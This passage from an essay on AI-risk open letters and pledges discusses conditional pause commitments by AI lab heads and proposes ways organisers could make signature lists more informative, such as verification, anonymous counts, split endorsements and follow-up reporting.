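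Activists want lab heads to make conditional pledges too. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups to march in San Francisco on 11 July 2026. They planned to ask the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop developing more powerful models if every other major AI company, and China, did the same. According to the campaign group Stop The AI Race, Hassabis said at Davos in January that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Amodei said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were involved.

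Amodei's condition names one rival, while the marchers' includes a whole country. A chief executive certain that China would never stop could accept the marchers' version without expecting to give up anything. A promise to pause for a month if two named competitors did the same would be riskier for someone who didn't mean it. *AI companies' commitments* recommends conditional promises of this kind when a safety measure would be costly and ineffective for one lab alone. It adds that the lab should explain what assurance it would accept from the others, because without that explanation it can always say that its condition hasn't been met.

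### Which simpler changes would help?

Organisers can make a list easier to interpret without a threshold. They have already tried some simpler changes, but others are still proposals, at least for the four main AI risk statements.

| Change | Tried? | Effect on cost and numbers | What the audience could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified names | Yes | Slightly more effort; removes fakes | Who signed |
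| Anonymous counts | Yes | Lower risk, so more signers | How many people sign when it is safer |
| Personal comments | Yes, as an option | More effort and exposure for those who comment | What some signers meant |
| Number of people invited | No | No cost to signers | The signing rate |
| Separate signatures for danger and remedy | No | A little more effort; fewer reasons to refuse | Which part each signer accepts |
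| A date for reporting on follow-through | No | A later cost for people who do nothing | Whether signers acted |

Verification needn't expose signers to much risk. The organisers of the Leiden Declaration, a mathematicians' statement about AI, let people confirm who they are through ORCID, a registry of researchers, or an email address. According to the *Sign the Declaration* page, academics who use a university address get a badge showing its domain, and the organisers delete the full address after a short moderation period. The badge lets readers tell academics from the general public, but it doesn't show whether someone knows anything about AI. The organisers of a walkout couldn't fully copy this system, because they would have to keep the names until the walkout was triggered.

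Anonymous counts require more trust in the organisers. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the employees who published a letter criticising Amazon's approach to AI in late November 2025 were all unnamed. Readers had to take the organisers' word that the signers existed. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* found that about half of the more than 450 people who had by then signed the February 2026 letter on military AI gave their names. With a mixed list, journalists can contact some of the named signers to check that the organisers verified the signatures.

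Organisers could also say more about anonymous signers without identifying them. In akrolsmir's copy of "Pacing the Frontier", each anonymous entry shows only an employer. The audience would learn much more from a summary such as "40 of Anthropic's anonymous signers train models", which would be safe to publish as long as each group was large.

Comments help most when signers answer the same question. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" labelled all comments on the statement's page as personal views, which allowed employees to go further than their companies. But few signers commented, and more than half of those who did on launch day took no position on slowing down. The organisers could have required everybody to say whether they wanted a slowdown now, wanted only the option of one, or were undecided. Answering would have taken seconds, though the requirement might have put off people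 who signed because the text left the matter open.

Signatures would mean even more if people could sign separately for the danger and the remedy. Reactions to the march show why. One commenter broadly agreed with its demand and might have joined, but didn't accept the organisers' stated belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Another also rejected that belief but pledged anyway.

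Suppose 100 experts see a statement that describes a danger and calls for a ban. Twenty-five agree with both parts, 40 agree only with the description of the danger, 5 agree only with the ban, and 30 agree with neither. If people sign only when they agree with everything, the statement gets 25 signatures. With a separate box for each part, the organisers could report that 65 experts agree about the danger and 30 support a ban. A government would then know that most of the experts are worried and that most of the worried ones don't support a ban.

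Campaigners may not want the government to know if few worried experts support the proposed remedy. They publish statements to persuade people, and opponents could quote the low number. The same concern discourages organisers from publishing how many people they invited. Trask counted 1,095 signatures at three companies. That sounds more impressive than 4% of the combined workforce, which is the share these signatures represent according to the figures that Zvi reproduces. If the organisers had approached only 1,500 people, the response rate would have been remarkably high, and they would have had good reason to announce it.

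Invitations are hard to count because people forward them. With personal links, organisers could count the people they approached directly and report everyone else separately. For a public petition with no invitation list, the best substitute is to choose a defined group in advance, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, and report how many of its members signed.

A reporting date would make a signature more like a commitment. For example, the organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" could write to every signer in January 2027, six months after the launch, and ask whether they still agreed and what they had done about it. An engineer might have little to report beyond a conversation with a manager. A company that endorsed the text could list the bills it had supported or opposed and the money it had spent on pacing tools.

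The questions would have to be about things outsiders can check, or the answers would go unverified, as UN Global Compact members' progress reports do. Some signers wouldn't reply, and their silence could have many causes, such as embarrassment or a changed email address, so the organisers should also publish the response rate. Even an incomplete public record would make signatures harder to forget than Musk's was three and a half years after the pause letter.
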